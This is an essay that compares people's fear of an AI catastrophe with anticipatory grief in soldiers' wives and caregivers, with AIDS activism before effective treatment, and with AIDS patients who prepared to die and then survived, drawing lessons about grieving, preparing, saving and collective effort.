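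Avoiding thoughts of death may do a patient little harm if the doctors are already doing what they can. The researcher has more reason to question whether she is avoiding the subject, because she might be able to reduce the danger. She can check by reviewing what she did in the past year. If she has neither planned for her 40s nor acted on the risk, she is probably avoiding both outlooks rather than holding them.

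## Grief before a loss: from soldiers' wives to cancer patients' relatives

People who expect to lose someone often begin to grieve before the death. The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann named this "anticipatory grief" during the Second World War, after seeing it in the families of men who had gone to fight. His example was a soldier who came home, so it is a closer match for the fear of AI catastrophe than most later research, which is about the relatives of patients who were probably going to die.

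### The soldier who came back

*Az akut gyász tünettana és kezelése* (Lindemann, 1998) is the Hungarian translation of Lindemann's 1944 paper on acute grief. It draws on interviews with 101 people, some of whom had lost relatives in the Cocoanut Grove fire, which killed nearly 500 people in a Boston nightclub in 1942. Lindemann thought recovery depended on "grief work", which meant loosening the tie to the dead person, getting used to a world without them and forming new relationships.

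Lindemann was surprised to also find genuine grief in people who had not lost anyone. A father or son had joined the armed forces, and the patient feared for him so much that she went through the whole process of grieving in advance. She became depressed, thought about him constantly, pictured every way he might die and worked out how she would manage afterwards. Lindemann thought this could protect people against the shock of a sudden death notice, but that it became a handicap if the man survived. One soldier just back from the front complained that his wife no longer loved him and was demanding an immediate divorce. Lindemann concluded that her grief work had been so effective that she had freed herself from her husband, and that the couple would have to rebuild their relationship.

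Lindemann's explanation is plausible, and he wrote that many observations supported it. But he described only one couple, and he gave the husband's complaint rather than the wife's account. She may have met someone else or married in a hurry before her husband left, or the war may have changed him. A wife in wartime Britain said she had taken no interest in anything for so long that she couldn't be interested even in her husband's return, which sounds more like numbness than completed mourning. Another reason for caution is the tendency to blame wives, which the historian Susan Carruthers describes in the Vietnam era. American military psychiatrists diagnosed "syndromes" in waiting wives, and wives again took the blame when returned prisoners' marriages collapsed.

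Even the possibility of finishing grief in advance matters for people who fear AI. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War and about 400,000 died, so a wife who finished grieving in advance was far more likely to see her husband again than not. Many people who worry about AI also think humanity will probably survive. If they detach themselves from their friends, their plans and the future in general, they may reach 2040 with all of these intact but no longer care about them.

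A soldier's wife usually learned her husband's fate by the end of the war, but nobody will announce that the danger from AI is over. In this respect, people who fear it are more like the relatives of missing people in Italy studied in *The Endless Grief in Waiting*. Psychologists call these relatives' situation "ambiguous loss". They can't properly mourn someone who may be alive, or carry on as if he will return.

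### Why researchers stopped expecting it to help

After the war, many clinicians adopted the hopeful part of Lindemann's idea. They reasoned that if grief is work, people who start early should have less left to do when the death comes.

According to the Institute of Medicine's *Adults' Reactions to Bereavement* (1984), experts generally agreed that advance warning of a death helps relatives, because they can take in what is happening and settle quarrels with the dying person, which reduces anger and guilt later. Experts still disagreed about whether grieving early makes the loss less painful. Some had seen relatives begin to detach from the patient as soon as they heard the diagnosis. Others had found that people threatened with a loss typically become more attached, the opposite of what Lindemann thought had happened to the soldier's wife.

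Many early studies did not measure grief before the death. They compared widows who had expected their husband's death with widows who had not. But a long illness also gives a wife time to nurse her husband, sort out the money and say goodbye, so a better outcome among the widows who had expected the death would not show that grieving early had helped.

Robert Fulton, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, wrote about anticipatory grief in 1971 and later became one of the concept's main critics. In *Anticipatory Grief*, he and Gottesman objected that the field's theories and methods were inconsistent and called for a rethink. He eventually doubted that the concept had much theoretical or practical value. Graham Fulton, Madden and Minichiello argued in *The social construction of anticipatory grief* (1996) that people had accepted the idea uncritically, mainly on the authority of a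 medical model that treats grief as a set of predictable symptoms.

The most thorough test is *Do we need to change our understanding of anticipatory grief in caregivers?* (Nielsen, Neergaard and colleagues, 2016), a review of 34 studies that measured caregivers' grief or their preparedness for the death. Most of the studies followed people over time. Caregivers who grieved intensely beforehand tended to do worse after the death and were more likely to develop "complicated grief", which stays severe for an unusually long time. Those who had felt prepared tended to do better.

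These are correlations, so they don't prove that early grief does harm. A husband may grieve hard both before and after his wife's death because he is devoted to her. He might even have suffered more if he had not started grieving early, but that is a guess, and the review found no evidence that grieving before a death reduces grief after it.

Many researchers therefore now use the term "pre-loss grief", which describes only when the grief happens. "Anticipatory" suggests that grieving before a death leaves less grieving to do afterwards. The newer term also covers losses that have already begun. In *Anticipatory Grief in Dementia*, a man called Patrick takes white wine to his mother on weekly visits to her nursing home. He stopped buying it at the home's restaurant because any glass might be her last and he wants it to be a good one. He is grieving for the mother he has partly lost as well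 as for her coming death, and he still enjoys the wine with her.

Some recent work still takes the older view. *Anticipatory Grief Among Family Caregivers of Cancer Patients in Home Palliative Care*, published in 2026, says that grief before a death may have benefits, such as helping caregivers prepare emotionally.

### Grieving and being prepared

Preparedness for death is how ready a patient or relative feels for a coming death. Researchers divide it into understanding what is likely to happen, making practical arrangements and being emotionally ready. It differs from grieving in advance, since a woman can cry every night about her husband's cancer without knowing where he keeps the insurance papers, while another has planned the funeral and feels fairly calm.

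*The Relationship Between Pre-Loss Grief, Preparedness and Psychological Health Outcomes* (Schmidt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey that measured pre-loss grief and preparedness in 299 German-speaking relatives of people with cancer. About half had at least moderate symptoms of depression, and slightly more than half had at least moderate anxiety. The table gives standardized coefficients. The first means that relatives who scored one standard deviation higher on grief scored about 0.39 standard deviations higher on depression, after allowing for preparedness, age and gender.

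| Outcome | Pre-loss grief | Preparedness for death |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.388 | Not significant |
| Anxiety | 0.429 | Not significant |
| Physical symptoms | 0.221 | −0.247 |
| Satisfaction with life | About −0.21 | Not significant |

Grief was associated with worse scores on every measure, while preparedness was associated only with fewer physical symptoms such as pain and tiredness. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they could not tell whether grief made people depressed or depression made them grieve more. They recruited partly through Facebook support groups, and 90% of the relatives were women. They measured preparedness with three questions, and the answers were not very consistent with one another. A crude measure can hide a real connection, so the blanks in the last column are weak evidence that preparedness makes no difference to mood.

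The same survey showed that grief and preparedness can go together. *Factors associated with pre-loss grief and preparedness in relatives* (Schmidt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) examined how likely each relative thought the patient was to die, on a scale from 0 to 100%, much like a P(doom). Relatives who gave higher figures grieved more (0.241) and also felt more prepared (0.347). Those who felt closer to the patient grieved more but were not significantly more or less prepared. Relatives who relied on coping strategies such as acceptance and emotional support grieved less and felt more prepared, and the reverse was true of those who relied on strategies such as denial and self-blame.

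Eighteen months later, Schmidt, Treml and colleagues (2026) contacted the relatives again for *Change of pre-loss grief in relatives of cancer patients*. They could follow only 52 of them, because most had not left contact details and 36 of those who replied had already lost the patient. On a scale from 1 to 5, average grief among the 52 had fallen from 3.45 to 3.02. Emotional pain accounted for most of the fall. Other parts of grief, such as longing for the past and feeling that life would be empty without the patient, had not changed significantly. Relatives who had grieved more at the start were more anxious at the end (0.335), even after the researchers adjusted for their initial anxiety, but they were not significantly more depressed.

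These 52 relatives resemble people who fear AI catastrophe in one respect, since they had lived for a year and a half with a feared death that had not happened. The sharpest pain may ease over such a period while the sense of loss remains. But the study didn't record how the patients were doing, so some relatives may have felt better because the cancer had receded. The result for anxiety only just reached statistical significance. Relatives who saw a psychotherapist more than once a month improved more than the rest, but only three did so.

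Talking about death seems to be one useful way to prepare for a loss. *Psychosocial factors affecting the bereavement experience of relatives of palliative-stage cancer patients* (Hasdenteufel and Quintard, 2022) reviews a Japanese survey of 9,123 bereaved relatives. Depression and complicated grief were less common among those who had discussed the end of life, and even less common when the discussions had started early. However, the relatives were recalling these discussions after the death, and families who can talk about dying may also be better at coping in other ways.

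Some people prepare very little for a death and mourn even less before it happens. For *Anticipatory grief and experience of providing at-home palliative care among informal caregivers*, Bilić, Skokandić and Puljak (2022) interviewed eight people in Zagreb who were looking after a dying husband or wife. Most put off thinking about the death because mourning someone who was still alive felt like deserting them. One woman kept reminding herself of Scarlett O'Hara's line about tomorrow in *Gone with the Wind*. She begged the doctors to tell her the next step, but they had no further treatment to offer her husband. People working to prevent an AI catastrophe still have next steps to take, so they have a better reason than she did to put off mourning.

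### Mourning a life without AI

In November 2025 a man who works on AI risk wrote on LessWrong that he had looked at his only pair of winter boots and thought he would probably never buy another. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. He also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, so on average he expects a far longer and happier life than he would have had without AI. But he wrote, "I still mourn a life without AI."

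He had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one. Extinction would prevent that, but he thinks success would too, because superintelligence would change the world beyond recognition. He considered living that life in a simulation but decided against it, because he didn't want to raise simulated children who felt nothing, and he thought it would be wrong to raise children with feelings in a worse world than the one outside.

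Much of his loss therefore doesn't depend on whether AI turns out to be lethal. Some readers thought it was a mistake to grieve for this part. One expected to feel mainly relief if AI went well. Another argued that people can mourn now only because they see what will disappear but not yet the better things that will replace it, and that afterwards only gratitude would make sense. That seems too simple, since an emigrant can be glad she moved and still miss her old street for the rest of her life.

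Another reader raised a more awkward objection, telling him that he could have a family and simply didn't want one under these conditions. She pointed out that his own parents had raised him for a world unlike the one they grew up in, and she put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%. If she is right and he never has children, he will have missed having a family because of his forecast rather than because of AI, much as the soldier's marriage may have ended because his wife expected him to die. He has not withdrawn from everything, though. He told another reader that he would devote his life to improving the odds if he could, and that people in his field were doing so.

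Other people grieve for their children's futures. A father in the same discussion feared that his son might have to merge with machines to keep up. He added that if the world ended tomorrow, he would still have loved their two years together. The student Parv Mahajan was grieving for the world itself. Some of these losses, like Patrick's, had already happened. The couple who put off a second child, for example, were already living without one.

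### Grief with no bereavement to follow

Lindemann saw early grief as protection against the shock of learning of a death. The evidence doesn't support the idea that grieving early makes bereavement easier, and even if it did, it wouldn't help with extinction, which would leave no one to be bereaved. Two of the three tasks in his grief work, getting used to a world without the dead and forming new relationships in it, would never arise. The third, loosening the tie to what one loves, would only spoil the time that remains.

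A cancer patient's wife grieves for him and for her life without him, but someone who expects human extinction expects to die too, and grieves for themselves as well as their children. Dying patients also grieve in advance, as Bilić and colleagues note, and their grief may be the closer comparison, but most of the studies are about relatives.

This argument covers only extinction. If AI transforms the world without killing everyone, or takes control and leaves survivors, people will have to live on without the careers and customs they had expected. Grieving early might help them, but the research on caregivers suggests that they shouldn't count on it.

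So nobody should force themselves to grieve about AI as a kind of training, or expect to move through fixed stages to acceptance. The Institute of Medicine avoided the word "stages" even for ordinary bereavement, because people's reactions overlap and the word leads others to judge where a mourner ought to be by now. The remaining reason to grieve is simply that people are sad when they think they may lose something they love, and they don't have to justify this by its results. Through grief they can also learn what they care about most while they still have time to enjoy it or protect it. Grief becomes a problem when it drives their decisions. One of Lindemann's patients, a businessman whose wife had died in the fire, planned to sell his house and furniture and give away everything that reminded him of her. It took long conversations for him to see that he was making bad decisions to avoid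 the pain.

### What being prepared could mean

Nobody can be prepared for extinction in the sense the German survey measured, since there would be no life afterwards to be ready for. People can still prepare for the years before it and for the many outcomes that are bad but survivable.

Understanding what might happen would include knowing that a forecast is uncertain and deciding in advance what would change one's mind. Uncertainty can stop people from planning. In *Between hope and future planning*, a study of people caring for relatives with dementia, grief led some to arrange the funeral, while others were unable to act because they could not tell whether death was near. A couple worried about AI could avoid this by choosing steps that don't depend on when a catastrophe might happen. They could keep some savings, learn skills useful in several kinds of job, and store food and water in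 case an AI-enabled attack cuts off the power.

The conversations matter at least as much. One reader of the essay about winter boots had told his parents to take better care of their health, and his wife that they should both expect to change jobs often. He found it freeing to talk about this outside his usual circle. Couples might also discuss what each would regret not having done in five years, a conversation worth having even if they live to be 90.

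Emotional readiness is the hardest part to define. It might mean being able to think about a possible loss for an hour and then cook dinner, which is close to the double awareness that therapists encourage in cancer patients. It can't mean no longer caring, since that was the soldier's complaint about his wife.

A soldier's wife could have prepared for her husband's death by opening a bank account in her own name, training as a bookkeeper and asking her sister to live nearby. She would have needed all of this if he had been killed, and would have had no reason to regret it if he had come home.

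## AIDS activism and a prognosis that patients helped to change

In the 1980s, people with AIDS faced a worse prognosis than most soldiers did. A soldier's wife could do little to bring her husband home alive, but thousands of people with AIDS, along with their friends and doctors, set out to change their prognosis. It had changed within about ten years, although activists were only part of the reason.

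### A fatal disease of the young

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys immune cells called T cells until infections that are mild in healthy people become deadly. American doctors first reported it in 1981. *Survival with the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1987) reports that 5,833 people diagnosed in New York City before 1986 had about a 49% chance of living one year and a 15% chance of living five. Bacchetti, Osmond and colleagues replied in *Survival with AIDS in New York* that patients in their own San Francisco studies had done substantially worse.

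Many people concluded that doctors could offer only palliative care. Activists later told the sociologist Steven Epstein how much this attitude had frustrated them (*Impure Science*, 1996). *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) suggests some reasons why they didn't accept it. Many were in their twenties and thirties, an age when people aren't expected to wait quietly for death. After 1985 a blood test could detect infection years before people fell ill, so they had time and strength to act. Gay men, the group hit hardest in the United States, also had organizations, money and political experience from their campaigns for civil rights.

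The first drug, AZT, arrived in 1987. Researchers had stopped its main trial early because 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. But about a quarter of those taking it became anemic, and a year's supply cost $8,000 to $10,000. Aboulafia (2023), in *High Grade Anal Dysplasia in People Living with HIV*, puts the benefit of the early drugs at 12 to 18 months, so patients had a little more time but still expected to die.

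### Patients who learned the science

Mark Harrington was writing film scripts in New York when he joined ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, a protest group founded in 1987. He knew little science, so he stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense. She decided that medicine was a subculture with its own lingo, like surfing.

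The activists soon knew enough to find fault with the trials. Terry Sutton wanted to enter a study of a drug that might save him from going blind, but the researchers excluded him because he had already tried another drug, which might distort their results. Patients who did get into trials often broke the rules. In the AZT trial, some opened their capsules and tasted the contents to find out whether they had the drug or the placebo, and some pooled their pills with other patients so that everyone would get at least a partial dose. Activists argued that researchers' insistence on perfectly clean data was making the data less reliable, because desperate people will lie and cheat to get treatment. Some statisticians agreed that looser rules would produce more useful trials.

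Some patients and local doctors ran trials of their own. In May 1987 a group of activists asked Anthony Fauci, who led the federal institute responsible for testing AIDS drugs, to recommend pentamidine for preventing the pneumonia that killed many patients. Fauci refused because nobody had shown that it worked. One of the activists, Michael Callen, told his colleagues in New York that they would have to test it themselves. They did, as did a group of doctors in San Francisco. Fauci's institute did not begin recruiting patients until June 1988. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved inhaled pentamidine based on these two community studies. It had never before approved a drug solely on data from community doctors.

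### From the street to the committee room

On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters in Maryland because they blamed the agency for keeping drugs from dying people. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about 200 people. ACT UP had prepared a 35-page handbook explaining how the FDA approved drugs and what should change. When activists met FDA officials two weeks later, they dropped the theatrics and concentrated on a few points.

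The FDA had already begun to make concessions. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* lists a 1987 rule that let patients get experimental drugs outside trials, a faster approval process in 1988 and another access program in 1990. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits ACT UP's confrontations with speeding up approval by two or more years. But the activists had powerful allies in conservatives, who had for years wanted to loosen the FDA's rules.

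Activists also wanted a say in which drugs researchers tested. In May 1990 a thousand of them protested at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the main network of AIDS trials. Many researchers on the network's committees didn't want patients at their meetings. Fauci eventually overruled them, opened the meetings and gave 22 community representatives regular seats. In a later interview, *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he said the old rules had worked well for other diseases but were wrong for HIV, "and the activists knew it."

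The seats helped to split the movement. Most of the activists who mastered the science were well-educated white men. Women in ACT UP had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with officials who were by then socializing with the men, and the women proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials. Harrington and his colleagues left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). In 1992 he and Gregg Gonsalves read every AIDS grant the NIH had made and proposed a better way to organize the research. Senator Ted Kennedy based legislation on their report.

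### Second thoughts about speed

To approve drugs faster, the FDA needed something it could measure before patients died. Activists pressed it to accept T-cell counts, on the theory that a drug that raised the count would also prolong life. Epstein thinks that without the activists, the agency would not have accepted T-cell counts as evidence in 1991, or licensed the combination of AZT and a similar drug, ddC, in 1992.

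In 1993 two large trials undermined the theory. The European Concorde trial gave AZT immediately to 877 infected people without symptoms and told another 872 to wait. The first group had higher T-cell counts, but 92% of its members were alive after three years, compared with 93% of the second. The result was open to argument because 282 people in the second group had started AZT early. An American trial then tested AZT and ddC in sicker patients. In that trial, 42% of those on AZT developed a serious illness or died, compared with 43% of those on ddC and 39% of those on both, differences that could easily have been due to chance.

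TAG now had doubts about the policy its members had fought for. It argued that easy approval encouraged companies to produce mediocre drugs related to AZT, and that some then neglected the follow-up studies they owed. Patients were paying for toxic drugs and relying on the manufacturer's claim that they worked. "That's supposed to be empowerment?" asked TAG member Spencer Cox. TAG wanted trials of up to 5,000 people for the next generation of drugs, and a program to supply patients who couldn't wait.

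Activists in San Francisco thought TAG's members had started to think like scientists and were forgetting people who needed treatment now. The right policy depends partly on how long a patient has to live. Someone with six months left may sensibly take a drug on weak evidence, but someone who feels well and could take it for years needs to know whether it does more good than harm.

### Vancouver and the fall in deaths

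The next generation of drugs did work. Protease inhibitors block an enzyme that HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. The virus mutates so fast that it soon resists any one drug, but it is much less likely to resist several at once, so researchers combined protease inhibitors with older drugs. In one trial of 1,090 patients with advanced disease, 4.8% of those given the protease inhibitor ritonavir died, compared with 8.4% of those given a placebo. The trial provided the evidence TAG had been asking for, on deaths as well as blood counts.

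At the International AIDS Conference in Vancouver in the summer of 1996, researchers reported that the new drug combinations suppressed the virus and restored patients who had been close to death. Doctors and journalists called this the "Lazarus effect", Aboulafia writes. *The fields of HIV and disability* describes a much gloomier conference in Geneva two years later, when the side effects and drug resistance had become clear. But figures from Oncology NEWS International's *Rate of Decline in AIDS Deaths Falls by More Than Half* show that far fewer Americans were dying.

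| Year | US deaths from AIDS | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 49,351 | — |
| 1996 | 36,792 | −25% |
| 1997 | 21,222 | −42% |
| 1998 | 17,047 | −20% |

In *Trends in AIDS Incidence*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) attributed the first part of this fall mainly to the drugs. Deaths then leveled off, averaging about 17,500 a year from 1999 to 2008, according to CDC's *HIV Surveillance*. Not everyone benefited equally. In 1997 deaths fell 51% among white Americans but 35% among African Americans, CDC reported, and most patients in poor countries couldn't get the drugs at all.

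### How much of this was the activists' doing

Effective treatment for AIDS would probably still have come if nobody had protested at the FDA. Activists did not discover HIV or invent the drugs that controlled it. *From GRID to gridlock* traces those drugs to laboratory work, such as finding the structure of an enzyme that the virus uses to copy itself and learning to measure the amount of virus in the blood. By 1994, taxpayers were spending about $1.3 billion a year on AIDS research, and drug companies developed the protease inhibitors hoping to sell them.

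Without activists, treatment might well have come later. The virologist Robert Gallo said in 1994 that without them he probably wouldn't have had four drugs in trials. Gazzard (2014), who had seen more than 15,000 patients, calls the activists' role "overwhelmingly positive" in *30 years of HIV* and credits both their pressure and academic research. But the researcher Donald Abrams complained that activists' insistence on T-cell counts had set AIDS research back ten years, which Epstein considers an exaggeration.

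Epstein finished his book just before Vancouver, so he could not judge what activists contributed to the results announced there. He thought activists had changed how researchers ran trials and which patients could join. He also thought they had probably done the most good by speeding up the arrival of drugs for the infections that kill people with AIDS. Those drugs kept some patients alive longer. But he concluded that neither activists nor scientists could produce a cure through commitment alone.

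If the whole decline in the table had come one year later, about 32,000 more Americans would have died of AIDS by the end of 1998. Nobody can say whether activists brought the decline forward by a year, a month or not at all, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. But they removed so many obstacles that they seem likely to have brought it forward somewhat.

### Nursing the dying and fighting for drugs

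While they waited for better drugs, people with AIDS and their friends also looked after one another as they died. Larry Kramer, who helped start ACT UP in New York, had earlier co-founded Gay Men's Health Crisis, which supported patients and published a newsletter on treatments. *The continuing role of communities affected by HIV in sustained engagement* describes the same mixture of support and campaigning in Uganda's AIDS Support Organization. The protest at the FDA followed a display of the AIDS quilt in Washington, whose panels friends and relatives had sewn in memory of the dead.

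In 1983 a group of American patients drew up the Denver Principles, claiming the right to be equal partners in the response to AIDS and to live and die with dignity. *The Changing Narratives of Death, Dying, and HIV in the United Kingdom* (Catalan, Ridge and colleagues, 2020) quotes the principles and draws on interviews with 51 people who had lived through the British epidemic or worked in it. A patient remembered a ward of 12 where eight died in one week. Friends planned funerals with show tunes instead of hymns. One doctor said that remembering the deaths and funerals gave him and his colleagues strength in "fighting to get drugs tested".

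Grief gave these people a reason to fight, and they could accept that a friend was dying without accepting that the next one had to. But doing both was exhausting. A nurse told Catalan and colleagues that he had nightmares about his dead patients and found one day that he had forgotten how to take blood pressure. Activist groups also kept losing their leaders to the disease, including Sutton, who died in 1989.

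### A small share of a large effort

A danger is collectively influenceable if many people acting together can change how likely it is, even though none of them alone can make a noticeable difference. AIDS mortality was an example. The demonstrators outside the FDA together put pressure on it to change its rules, though one demonstrator more or less would have made no difference to those rules.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 30%, and that 10,000 people working together could cut it to 28%. If they share the credit equally, the sum is:

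2 percentage points ÷ 10,000 people = 0.0002 percentage points each, or two in a million

0.000002 × 8.2 billion people = about 16,000 lives each

The 16,000 lives are an average over possible outcomes. In most of them, the group's work makes no difference because humanity survives or dies out regardless. In 2% of them, it saves everyone. A person who says "my work can't change a 30% risk" is right that two in a million is tiny, but it is a share of an enormous number of lives.

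The same share adds almost nothing to the worker's own chance of survival. A worker who cared only about their own life would do better to wear a seat belt and leave the work to the other 9,999. Patients in the AZT trial faced a similar conflict. Sharing pills improved each patient's own odds, but the more they shared, the longer researchers could take to show that AZT worked, and everyone else had to wait for the answer.

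The calculation also assumes that the work lowers the risk, which is the hardest thing to know. If 10,000 people raised the risk from 30% to 31%, perhaps by helping to make dangerous systems more useful, each person's share would be about 8,000 lives lost. Dividing the effect equally is also a simplification, since a few people may do most of the good and others none.

AIDS activists backed many drugs that failed. In the late 1980s Kramer accused the FDA of withholding eight promising drugs. By the end of 1995 the agency had approved six drugs against the virus, and only one of them, ddC, had been on his list. In January 1993 TAG and ACT UP threatened to boycott the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche for being slow to develop a new kind of drug called a tat inhibitor, and another activist wanted the government to seize it. Within months the company had found that the drug didn't work at the doses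 tested. The movement as a whole may have saved many lives, but a person who joined the tat inhibitor campaign probably didn't save any by doing so.

### When a forecast depends on who believes it

Like the figures for Gould's cancer, the New York survival figures reflected the treatments of their time. If patients, researchers and companies had all concluded that AIDS would always be fatal, nobody would have developed better drugs, and patients diagnosed in 1996 would have died about as fast as the New York patients had. The pessimists would have seemed right, and nobody would have known that their pessimism was part of the reason.

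The same thing could happen with AI. If an expert announces that nothing can reduce the 30% risk, and the 10,000 people believe it and give up, the risk will stay at 30%, as the expert predicted. Yudkowsky's forecasts could have this effect, since they had already discouraged at least one alignment researcher. Reassuring forecasts can also do harm if people hear that the risk will fall to 28% and stop the work that would have lowered it. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving one figure with action and another without, as doctors do for chemotherapy.

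But hope doesn't make a problem solvable. AIDS activists were hopeful in the late 1980s, and most of the drugs they hoped for failed. If superintelligence can't be made safe and governments can't be persuaded to stop it, believing otherwise won't help. Despair can make a gloomy forecast come true only when people could have changed the outcome.

### What AIDS activists could learn from

By 1995 AIDS was killing nearly a thousand Americans a week. Some people, including the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, denied that HIV was the cause, but activists never had to persuade anyone that people were dying. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, might happen only once, and reasonable people might keep disputing the danger until then.

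AIDS researchers could also learn from patients' deaths when they were wrong, and they had 15 years to do so between the first reports of AIDS and the Vancouver conference. The Concorde trial compared two groups of people and found that starting AZT early did not prolong life, and there were still patients to help and researchers to try something else. If the first AI system capable of killing everyone does so, nobody will be left to try again.

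People working on AI can still run trials on weaker systems and learn from accidents that aren't catastrophic. Good behavior in a weaker system, though, may be like a higher T-cell count, which was encouraging and easy to measure but didn't show that patients would live longer.

Drug companies also stood to make money from keeping patients alive, so they and the activists both wanted faster approval. AI companies have a similar reason to welcome alignment research that makes their products more reliable. They have much less reason to welcome a halt, because the people calling for one are asking them not to build the product.

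## People with AIDS who prepared to die and then lived

When drug combinations began to control HIV in 1996, many people with AIDS had already arranged their lives around an early death. Some had spent their savings, left work, sold their life insurance or given up on having children. Then they recovered, sometimes within months. People who think AI may kill them within ten years now face the choices these patients faced before 1996.

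### Another 30 years of work

Catalan and colleagues interviewed 51 people about the British epidemic, 20 of whom were living with HIV. Many who fell ill before 1996 had never expected to need money for old age. They had been too sick to work, others had advised them to spend their life savings while they could, and they now had no pension. A man with hemophilia said the harder part was learning to stop living as if he would die soon. Laughing, he said he had been "hoping to get ill, retire and die", but found he would have to work for another 30 years.

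Some recoveries were dramatic. One man had so few T cells left that "you could give them names", and then the drugs rebuilt his immune system. Another man's first two drug combinations failed and the third helped very gradually, a recovery he called "Lazarus slowly". Someone who recovers that gradually has no particular day on which to start planning again.

For others the drugs came too late. A charity worker at the 1996 Vancouver conference got daily news of a colleague dying in London, who died on the conference's last day. A man with HIV thought this period was almost worse than the years before it for patients who read the good news and knew it wasn't for them. One mother, whose baby was born with HIV and died at three months, still finds it hard to hear how well such children do now.

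People also felt relief as funerals became rare and volunteers went back to their families and gardens. But survivors had lost many of the friends they might have grown old with, and one man said nobody had replaced them. Years later, survivors saw their doctors begin to retire, which they had never thought they would live to see.

For *Undying*, Nelson (2003) interviewed 18 people in the American Midwest and New South Wales who had felt they were dying and then improved on stronger treatment. They described waiting for a death that didn't come, feeling guilty for surviving and thriving, and being unable to reclaim their lives. They also described getting on with living, though they were still unsure how long the recovery would last. Interviews with 18 people can't show how common the guilt was.

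These studies also leave out everyone who died. A man who cashed in his pension in 1992, toured Italy and died in 1994 had planned well, but he is missing from interviews done in 2016. *Long-Term Survivors in a Cohort of People Living with HIV* reports that at one clinic, 93 of 210 people diagnosed between 1985 and 1994 lived for more than 25 years. Advice to spend everything would have been disastrous for those 93 but reasonable for many of the rest, and in 1990 no doctor could have told who would be in which group.

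### Children, hope and money

In *Case Series of Fertility Treatment in HIV-Discordant Couples (Male Positive, Female Negative)* (2011), Newmeyer, Tecimer and colleagues interviewed 12 couples in Ontario who had decided they wanted children after all. In each couple the man had HIV and the woman did not. Eight of the men had caught it from blood products for hemophilia, many of them in the 1980s. They had put off having children and devoted the time they thought they had left to staying alive. One man's doctor had told him not to bother getting married.

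Once the drugs worked, most of these couples turned to "sperm washing", which separates sperm from the virus in semen. A European study had found no infections in more than 3,300 attempts, but few Canadian clinics offered the procedure. By the time of the interviews, between 2007 and 2009, the couples had nine children by this method and three more couples were expecting. The women were 37 on average. Newmeyer and colleagues recruited only couples who had been to a fertility clinic, so the study doesn't show how many other people had become too old to have children or no longer had a partner.

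For *Finding Meaning* (2016), Russell, Martin and colleagues interviewed 38 people in Uganda who had been taking HIV drugs for more than a year. Before treatment, 31 had had serious infections, and some had been close to death. Most had regained their health and hope, and they valued the drugs enough to take them even when they had no food. Poverty now worried most of them more than HIV did. Peter, a 38-year-old father, lay awake wondering how he would feed his family and whether the school would send his child home.

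A survey from the same project found that people on treatment reported a better quality of life and less depression than a comparison group from the community. The researchers suggest that people who have been very ill judge ordinary health more generously, and that the patients had better medical care and made friends at the clinic. They warn that patients who cope this well are probably not typical.

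### Selling a life insurance policy

Before 1996, dying patients could raise money through a "viatical settlement". A company or investor paid the patient a lump sum for a life insurance policy, took over the premiums and collected the payout when the patient died. Before premiums, a buyer who paid $60,000 for a $100,000 policy would earn about 29% a year if the patient died after two years, but less than 3% a year if the patient lived another 20.

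A writer for POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, sold a life insurance policy for 60% of its value in 1996, just as the new drugs arrived. In POZ's *still here*, the writer calls the sale a gamble, "my money or my life," and describes getting a friendly e-mail from the company every four months, perhaps with birthday wishes, to find out whether its client was still alive.

The buyers lost money on many of these policies. In July 1996 the Roanoke Times reported that the viatical company Dignity Partners had stopped buying policies from people with AIDS, and that its shares had fallen 77% since the new drugs came out. Activists were worried because patients still needed cash and nobody yet knew whether the drugs would keep working. *Technology, Monopoly, and the Decline of the Viatical Settlements Industry* (Sood, Alpert and Bhattacharya, 2005) found that the prices patients could get fell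 by more than their longer life expectancy explained.

Some investors were upset when the people whose life insurance policies they had bought survived. One threatened to sue a life insurance broker for fraud because the insured man, Morrison, had not died. The Independent reported that the broker bought the policies back, partly to spare Morrison further distress. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that an accountant traced two or so of the men whose policies his parents had bought. They were alive, taking the new medicine, and hoped the family "didn't wish them any bad luck."

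Patients who sold their life insurance policies and then lived were better off than those who had spent their savings. The buyer took the risk that the patient would live, and the patient kept the money either way. But any partner or child who would have needed the payout lost it, and a person with HIV could seldom buy another policy.

The sales also give some evidence of how well patients judged their own prospects. *Market Evidence of Misperceived Prices and Mistaken Mortality Risks* (Bhattacharya, Goldman and Sood, 2003) compared actual sales with those expected from people who knew their risk of dying and from people who were mistaken about it. The actual sales were closer to those expected from mistaken people. People estimating the risk from AI have less guidance than these sellers, who had a diagnosis and a doctor.

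Nobody can sell a policy that pays out on human extinction, because no one would be left to collect. A person who expects the world to end can have more to spend now only by borrowing or not saving, and either way they themselves bear the financial risk of surviving.

### Whether to save for retirement

Nate Soares still has the 401(k), a tax-advantaged US retirement account, that he opened at Google, but he has paid nothing into it for about ten years. Gioino reports that Soares told an interviewer he is as sure of the outcome with AI as he would be in a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, though he can't say which piece will deliver checkmate. But whether it makes sense to save for retirement also depends on when that outcome arrives, and Soares has already lived through ten years in which he might have been saving. Not saving has probably cost him little, since he and Yudkowsky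 say they would be financially secure in old age anyway.

Pujol (2026) points out in *Je n'épargne pas pour ma retraite* that Elon Musk also advised people in January 2026 not to worry about retirement, but for the opposite reason. Musk expects AI to produce so much wealth that nobody will need savings.

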